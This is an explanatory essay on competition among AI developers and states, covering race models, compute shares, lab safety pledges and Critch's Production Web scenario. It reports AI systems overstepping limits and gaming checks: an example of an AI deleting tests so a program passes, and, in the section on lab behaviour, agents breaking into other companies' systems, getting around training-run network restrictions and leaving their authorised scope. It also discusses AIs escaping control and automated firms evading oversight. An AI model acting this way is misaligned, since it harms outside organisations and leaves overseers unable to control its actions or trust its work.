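# Competition between a few AI powers and the danger it could pose to humanity

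## What multipolar competition means and who is competing now

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several actors have powerful AI and none can dominate the others. These actors could be states, companies or AI systems acting for themselves. An actor is an AI power if it controls enough advanced AI to shape world events. In a unipolar scenario, one actor, human or AI, dominates the rest. For example, the world would be multipolar if the United States, China and a few companies each had AI strong enough to stop the others from dictating terms. It would become unipolar if one of them used a head start to disarm the others.

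*Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry by Raemon and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, defines the term more loosely, as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That would include a future where AI fizzles out, which isn't really what people worry about. The narrower definition is also limited, because it describes only how the powers stand in relation to one another. One scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* ends with a handful of firms controlling AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. Everyone else would be at those firms' mercy even if the firms were evenly matched.

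### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Such a system could work as a tax lawyer one week and a chip designer the next. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use a stricter definition, which requires AGI to match the most competent humans, and they note that a few authors think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, it might design weapons that the best engineers could not understand even when given an explanation.

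Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI to make a program pass its tests, and it deletes the tests instead of repairing the program, it is misaligned. But an AI is always aligned with particular people. One that runs a dictator's army as he intends is well aligned with him, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not by itself end any rivalry.

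A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. A state would have one if its AI could find and disable every enemy missile submarine in an afternoon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how believers in such an advantage think it would arise. They expect AI to take over most of the work of AI research, so that whoever has the better AI also improves it faster and even a small lead widens. The leader then uses that lead to build weapons that cheaply neutralise everyone else's defences. On this view, a multipolar world lasts only until someone completes those steps.

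Structural risk is danger that comes from the situation actors are in, and it can arise without malice or error. For example, when fleets compete for the same fish, each captain sensibly catches what the others would otherwise take, and the fish run out. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought the idea into AI policy in a 2019 article for *Lawfare*, because they thought the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse left it out. Much of the worry about multipolar competition is about structural risk.

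### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the unipolar case a "singleton" and defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. The idea appealed to Bostrom partly because a singleton could solve problems that separate powers keep failing to solve, such as arms races. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) also includes a rather bleak chapter on multipolar outcomes.

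That chapter owes a good deal to the economist Robin Hanson, who had long argued that competition was the more likely future. *The Age of Em* (2016) gives his fullest account of it. Firms copy emulated human brains as cheaply as software, the copies compete for work, and wages fall to little more than the cost of the hardware that runs them. Many readers regarded this as a catastrophe, though Hanson did not. Andrew Critch's 2021 stories instead describe automated companies that crowd people out without any single system seizing power.

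### Who is in control

The term "rival AIs" covers several different situations. In the simplest, humans on every side firmly control their AIs. A general asks an AI for a plan, understands the answer and can reject it. The AI makes its owners stronger, but they still make the decisions, and the dangers are the familiar ones of arms races and war, with better weapons. People who expect the first builder of superintelligence to rule the world usually assume this kind of control. Amadori and colleagues point out that this assumption separates them from people who expect human extinction.

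People can also keep formal control after they have lost real control. For example, a general may still sign each plan, but an AI system produces it in four seconds, it runs to thousands of pages, and the officers who could have checked it have retired. The general could refuse to sign, but then his side would fight more slowly than the enemy. Competition is enough to cause this, even if every system does exactly what its owner asked, because whichever side takes back real control puts itself at a disadvantage.

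Alternatively, the AIs themselves may be the rivals, pursuing goals that no human gave them or that humans can no longer revise. Grouping them by country would then be misleading, because two systems in the same country could be on opposite sides. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself dominate the international order. If several escaped, humanity would be somewhat like a small country between great powers.

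One way to tell these situations apart is to ask what would happen if the people formally in charge ordered the AI to stop. Under firm control, it would stop and its owners could accept the consequences. Under nominal control, it would stop, but nobody dares to give the order. Where the AIs themselves are the rivals, it would keep running. A power could move from firm to nominal control too gradually for anyone to say when it happened, and its rival might change at a different rate.

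### Two dilemmas

The prisoner's dilemma, which mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950, is the standard model of why sensible rivals do things that leave them all worse off. In this example, two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model fully or cut the testing short. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's. Higher scores are better, and only their ranking matters.

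| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts testing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by testing. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Even certainty that B will test gives A no reason to test, because A gets its best result, 4, by cutting corners while B tests.

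The security dilemma looks similar but works differently. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950 for a situation in which one side's defensive measures make the other less secure and prompt it to respond. Robert Jervis later analysed it with a game in which both sides would prefer restraint.

| | B holds back | B builds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds up** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

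If A is sure that B will hold back, A's best move is to hold back too. But A may be unsure, so let *p* be the probability it assigns to B holding back. Holding back then scores 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and building up scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = ½, so A will hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Now suppose that being caught unprepared means conquest, and replace the 1 with −7. The two averages are then equal at *p* = 0.9, so A will build up unless it is at least 90 percent confident in B's restraint, even though neither side has more to gain from building up than before. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage is therefore dangerous even if it is false, because it makes each side need more confidence in the other before it will hold back.

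The remedy depends on which table fits. In a security dilemma, good enough evidence that one side is holding back can persuade its rival to hold back too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties. (Both tables leave out repetition, which gives rivals a chance to punish and reward each other.) Rendall and colleagues think the contest between the United States and China risks becoming an intense security dilemma, and an awkward one, since nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke China into racing. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI.

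### The field in late 2026

Five American developers probably have the most computing power for AI, or "compute": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The best public estimates come from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute then operating in the world. Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's total, but cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts use much of it. All five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual data.

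Some of the competing companies also rely on each other for computing power. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that depends on a competitor's data centre has less independent power than its models would suggest. Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

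The United States is often said to have 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent. Nicolas Miailhe repeats these figures, with 5 percent for the European Union, in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times that gives no source. The US and Chinese figures match *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted the performance of known AI supercomputers as of March 2025, so they were about eighteen months old when the column appeared. The same dataset shows China at about 40 percent at the start of 2022, but its compilers suspect that thin data may explain this peak. They also caution that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it.

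Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier estimate of 15 percent for China used a different method, so the lower figure is not evidence that China's share fell. Smuggling also makes that share harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its middle figure of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

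Still, no plausible correction brings China level with the United States. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on rated performance, but that followed a pause in official Nvidia exports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Both countries depend on Taiwan to some extent, and the United States depends on it heavily. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

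The models are much closer in capability than the chip counts are. Epoch AI combines test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (summer 2026). These numbers somewhat exaggerate the instability, because they count models rather than companies, so a company may sometimes be overtaking itself. The margins can also be tiny. In Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, each with an uncertainty of several points. The index also leaves out anything the companies have built but not yet shown.

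In the same table, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max of May 2026, scores 153.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached that level in November 2025, so by this measure China is about six months behind, with perhaps a seventh of the American compute. People disagree about whether compute or the six-month lag is the better guide to power. A lag that short looks close to parity today, but it might be decisive if AI comes to do most AI research.

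Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Many of the strongest of these models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the general index from January to May 2026. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. That leaves time to patch some software, but it doesn't keep a dangerous skill confined to five companies for long. In a test that Epoch AI published the same month, the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

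The companies are close competitors, the two states are unequal ones, and many others with free models follow a few months behind. This competition could lead to serious harm in several ways. A developer that expects to lose its lead within weeks has a reason to shorten its safety tests. Firms that automate to keep up with other automated firms may leave most people without wages, and later without much political influence. Between states, automated forces could escalate a clash faster than anyone can stop it, or a government that expects a rival to overtake it could decide to attack while it still can. And once AI systems negotiate with one another, for their owners or for themselves, they may use threats or make deals that harm people who have no say in the negotiations.

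## How racing to be first lowers safety

An AI developer can usually release a model sooner by testing it less. A developer that wins the race this way keeps most of the reward, but everyone shares the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off, and much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes it.

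### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds that success. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

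Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and since success is worth 1 and disaster 0, that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it concedes, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so conceding is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore overtake if

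*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can work this out too, so it sets *s* at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. This is the most safety it can choose and still win the race, and choosing less would add risk without any benefit.

If the leader's margin is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader sets its safety level, *s*, at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of 0.29. The follower would do so because, at maximum enmity, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster and prefers a 29 percent chance of success to none. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can set *s* at 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

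All of this can happen without the follower winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model and shows that, when luck plays no part, the follower's safety level settles at 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is the level of enmity. At maximum enmity, the follower takes no precautions and stays just close enough behind that the leader would risk losing the race by being more careful.

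The 80 percent figure isn't a forecast, because it depends on measuring capability and safety on the same scale, which nobody knows how to do for real laboratories. The model also assumes that more safety always means less speed, which isn't always true. A coding assistant that repairs a program is safer than one that deletes the tests, and it probably sells better. The model also treats capability as fixed, so teams can't respond to a race by buying more chips or stealing each other's work. Its finding that teams take more risks when the race is closer and when they mind losing more is more believable than the size of the effect.

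### More teams and more information

To see what happens across many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
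| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, the danger rises because the best team is likely to have a smaller lead over the second best. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race a little safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

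A team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capability can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it win, so it cuts fewer. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks with safety if they are weak, while teams that know everyone's take more risks whenever the race is close. More information doesn't always increase the danger under the paper's formulas, although its abstract concludes that it does. With μ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, two teams that know each other's capability have a 67 percent chance of disaster, compared with 78 percent if each knows only its own.

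Emery-Xu and colleagues revise the point further by adding luck, so that a state that leads by *d* in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and more than 99 percent if *m* is 30. In their main example, letting both sides see each other's capability makes the race more dangerous if *m* is above about 6 and safer if *m* is below that.

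States that learn they are far apart in a race compete less, because the leader will probably win anyway. If they learn they are nearly level, they are tempted to cut corners on safety, but the temptation is strong only if a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, similarly finds that a laggard with little capability won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

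AI developers know a good deal about each other, including from public tests that show their best models are nearly level. This knowledge is dangerous because close rivals have more reason to cut back on safety. How decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead determines who wins, is less clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (*m*) to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and developers today are largely improving known methods with more computing power. But the lead has changed so often that a small one does not seem to guarantee winning.

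The history of the atomic bomb fits the idea of decisiveness fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but the project's scientists had judged this improbable by the time of the first test, and the United States went ahead with it.

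In the missile race of the 1950s, bad information led the United States to build quickly. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with 40 American ones. But Emery-Xu and colleagues picked this case and others to illustrate their model, so the cases don't really test it. The missile case is also about building too many weapons rather than unsafe ones.

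Both models may be too optimistic about AI because, in their basic form, only the winner can cause a disaster. AI developers train and test dangerous systems whether or not they are winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add a version in which the loser's carelessness matters too. Each side's precautions then protect its rival as well as itself, so each has less reason to take them. If neither side knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum and both contribute equally to overall safety, each side takes half the precautions it would take in the basic version.

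### When racing makes sense

People who favour racing often say that if they don't build powerful AI, someone worse will. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when that is true.

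In their model, two countries each choose steady or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that develops steadily while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. If either of them accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and conflict between great powers. Against a steady rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

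(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating against a steady rival then gains a country 16, before subtracting *c*. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, instead of the 60 each would get if neither did. If *c* is 30, neither country wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to. This is a coordination game with the same structure as Jervis's version of the security dilemma, and the countries can avoid racing if each trusts the other to hold back.

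In both cases a country should accelerate if its rival does. But this result assumes that the first country to accelerate creates all the danger and a second racer adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each side becomes more careless when the other hurries, so two racers are probably more dangerous than one. If the added danger is large enough, a country could do better by holding back even when its rival is racing.

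Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens when countries invest over many rounds and AGI might arrive in any of them. In the simplest version, each country picks one policy and keeps it. With *c* at 10, the net temptation to accelerate is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to earn 6 more per round. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. It may be hard to sustain even when AGI seems far off, because a company or country that accelerates alone will often earn more in the meantime by selling better models.

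Restraint is easier if countries can punish each other. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, and the threat works when AGI is far enough off and mutual restraint leaves both better off than mutual acceleration. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could also create conditions for cooperation.

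*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the dangers grow with the prize. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the AI's capabilities would have to grow very quickly, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. But such quick growth would leave no time to develop ways of controlling the AI, which could defeat its owner's army as well as any other. If the owner did keep control, the few people in charge of the project could overpower the rest of their own country and end the democracy they were meant to defend. Rivals who saw these dangers coming might also attack first.

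They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. That threshold is very low, but as in any security dilemma, it rises steeply if being left behind means conquest.

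Much therefore depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race and have things go wrong. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would probably be so disastrous that the two outcomes are about equally bad. Someone who thinks control is a manageable engineering problem will disagree, and will see restraint as a gamble on the rival's good faith. In Katzke and Futerman's example of how restraint can fail, a government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it otherwise. If the government regards both outcomes as equally bad, it builds. If an agreement could reduce the chance of the rival building it to below 10 percent, the government would do better to hold back.

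Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three risks for the United States: losing the race, starting a war, and humanity losing control of AI. The risk of losing deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a country that provokes a race and then loses it has created the danger it feared. They think a race would make loss of control more likely by shortening the time available for alignment research, diverting money from it, encouraging secrecy and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse," in which many actors can each take a dangerous step and the least cautious one decides for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

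Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that catastrophe could come by several separate routes, including misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. A person can doubt some of these and still have reason to avoid a race. For example, if five such dangers were independent and each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 percent. However, some of that danger would exist without a race. Only the danger that racing adds counts against it, and nobody has a good estimate of that amount.

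### Using a lead for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks misalignment is a reason for the United States to get well ahead. A country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by spending extra months on alignment as AI begins to improve itself. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country with only a narrow lead would risk being overtaken if it spent those months on alignment.

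Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him on this point. A leader whose margin is at least as large as *e* can choose complete safety and still win. Another argument is that alignment research needs the most capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present two reasons for this view. Findings about weak systems may not apply to powerful ones, and powerful ones could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI down would also slow alignment research.

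Katzke and Futerman reply that a comfortable lead is hard to keep. If China could see that it was going to lose, it would have strong reasons to steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. It would have less reason to attack if it still thought it could win, but then the race would be too close to provide the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety. This argument is weaker if Beijing doesn't believe in superintelligence, but in that case there is less need to race against China. In a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues (2021), which Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

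Even a leader with time to spare might not use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Companies have also struggled to keep safety promises. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, then disbanded the team in 2024. Fortune reported that the team never received that computing power.

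On Epoch AI's index, the United States leads China by about six months, but the leading company often changes within weeks. An American company that stopped for three months to work on alignment would probably still be ahead of China, but it could easily fall behind two or three companies in California. Only the government, or the companies acting together, could use the national lead to make time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over the project eventually, but until it does, a lead over China may improve safety very little.

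### How the laboratories have behaved

Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety company, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

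This closely resembles the race model. The old promise set a level of safety regardless of what other companies did, while the new one makes safety depend on the size of a company's lead. A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses and a careless one overtakes it, the world may be no safer. But every company can make the same argument about the others. If each pauses only when it is well ahead, and none stays well ahead for long, none will pause.

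A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI then stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). After finding that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

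OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around the network restrictions on a training run. It stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Then, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Its competitors went ahead, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

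These pauses contradict the race model, which, taken literally, implies that companies this close together should take almost no precautions. One reason may be that the model includes only one kind of disaster, which hurts everyone equally. But a company whose AI breaks into another company's computers may itself face investigations, lawsuits and nervous customers, so caution can be in its own interest. The incidents may also have convinced the companies that their systems were more dangerous than they had thought. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, that would be an increase in *c*, and a large enough *c* makes restraint worthwhile.

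Still, this is only modest evidence that competition leaves room for safety. The summer's pauses lasted weeks and followed visible failures. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its big training run, even though it had just classed the model's hacking abilities as critical. Public information about the pauses also comes largely from the companies, so it is hard to judge how much work stopped. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product while its rivals were launching theirs. But OpenAI's own tests found the problem in that case, and the race model is mostly about the tests that a company in a hurry doesn't run.

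### Whether China is racing

The case for an American race to superintelligence depends on a rival racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubts that one is. In a 2026 essay, *The most dangerous fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors believe the story, and others stand to gain from it. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that restrictions on its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

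Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They don't yet see the level of secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States also hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

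Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build advanced AI. In 2017, well before the current American talk of a race, the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, says that it aims to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described a path to artificial superintelligence. The following month, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about the subject and that some Americans had noticed. Chinese buyers have also gone to great lengths to smuggle in advanced chips. The government has not announced that it is racing, but it presumably would not disclose a decision to do so in secret.

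None of this settles whether countries are racing, partly because people mean different things by the word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing if it makes decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before others. By that standard, they did not think anyone was racing to AGI in 2025. A company can want to build AGI, or a government can want a strong AI industry, without racing. Chip smuggling is to be expected if a country is racing, but also if ordinary businesses can't buy enough chips legally. The public evidence better fits a China that wants to keep up with the United States than one that is staking everything on superintelligence.

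Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about who tells the story also doesn't show that the story is false, or that it will stay false if American officials act on it. American companies are so closely matched that they would have reason to hurry even without Chinese competition. China matters more to how the government responds. Regulation is one of the few things that could slow all the American companies down at once, but the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation cite the risk of falling behind competitors.

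## How competition between automated firms could leave people out

Once AI systems are on sale, a firm that lets AI run more of its business may take customers from a firm that doesn't, even if every system has passed its safety tests. If other firms then automate to keep up, people could lose control of the economy without anyone having chosen that. The best-known account of how this might happen is in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He tells several versions of a story he calls the Production Web, and all of them end in human extinction.

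### The Production Web

The story begins with several technology companies selling software that studies a firm's accounts, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and even settle their quarrels, so firms in nearly every industry use it to replace managers and sometimes chief executives. Firms that keep people in these jobs make decisions more slowly and start to fall behind, which pushes them to automate too.

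The most automated firms can agree on deals quickly, and they begin to trade mainly with each other. Critch imagines them in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can make everything they need, so they no longer depend on outside firms. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including work on the software itself. Within a few years, most of these firms have no human workers. (Critch gives the workers generous retirement packages, so lost wages aren't what kills them.)

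Oversight then fails in several ways. Human-run banks are too slow for the automated firms, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors with no useful records. Directors can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. Legal cases are hard to bring because goods are cheap and plentiful, and the main test in antitrust law is whether consumers are better off. By the time people agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The firms no longer have to please people, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

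The early steps resemble what businesses already do, but the last goes much further. Critch says that each company aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production, while its real goals are encoded in a huge set of parameters that training adjusted to suit whatever was profitable early on. That explains why nobody notices the problem in time, but it doesn't fully explain why firms that began by serving customers and shareholders would end up destroying the air those people breathe.

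### Why it doesn't matter who automates first

Critch retells the story with different details. In the second version, firms automate their engineers first and their managers later. In the third, some banks automate to keep up with their customers, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But a few countries regulate more loosely to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence. Officials who want to shut down the firms find that they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

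In another version, which takes about two years, a company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Developers use the software to set up automated organisations that arrange business deals for a fee. By day 150, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, they are giving away 100,000 houses a day, so most people are delighted. In the second year, they cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

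Critch varies who automates first to show that the order doesn't change the outcome. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, meaning one that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep walking and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI, so that fixing or closing one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

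A process this robust probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure. If a firm brings back human managers, it becomes slower and loses business to more automated firms. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure on all firms at once, as well as make each AI system safer. He doesn't think every RAAP is harmful, and he supports a proposal to make regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

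Writing several stories with the same ending doesn't show that real economies are this hard to steer. Critch assumes that markets reliably punish inefficient firms, but some survive for decades because they have loyal customers or a valuable licence. A rule that applies to every competitor can also break the loop. For example, regulators require at least two pilots on large airliners, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one. The third version of the story describes how such rules could fail, but it depends on countries being unable to agree on a common standard.

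### Would aligned firms do this?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently left OpenAI, raised a more basic objection in the discussion below Critch's post. He argued that an automated firm aligned with its shareholders could compete just as well, because it would work as fast as the others, trade with them and reinvest most of its earnings. Competition explains the firm's high output, but not why it would stop using the proceeds to benefit its owners.

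Suppose one automated steel company serves its owners and another is run only to grow. For years both might build the same furnaces and sell to the same customers. But if the air were becoming dangerous, the first company's AI would warn its board and try to protect the air, because its owners need to breathe. Christiano thought a system was clearly misaligned if it satisfied people with each decision while leading them to their deaths. If so, Critch's firms endanger people because of the familiar problem of getting a single AI to do what its owners want, and competition only makes that problem worse.

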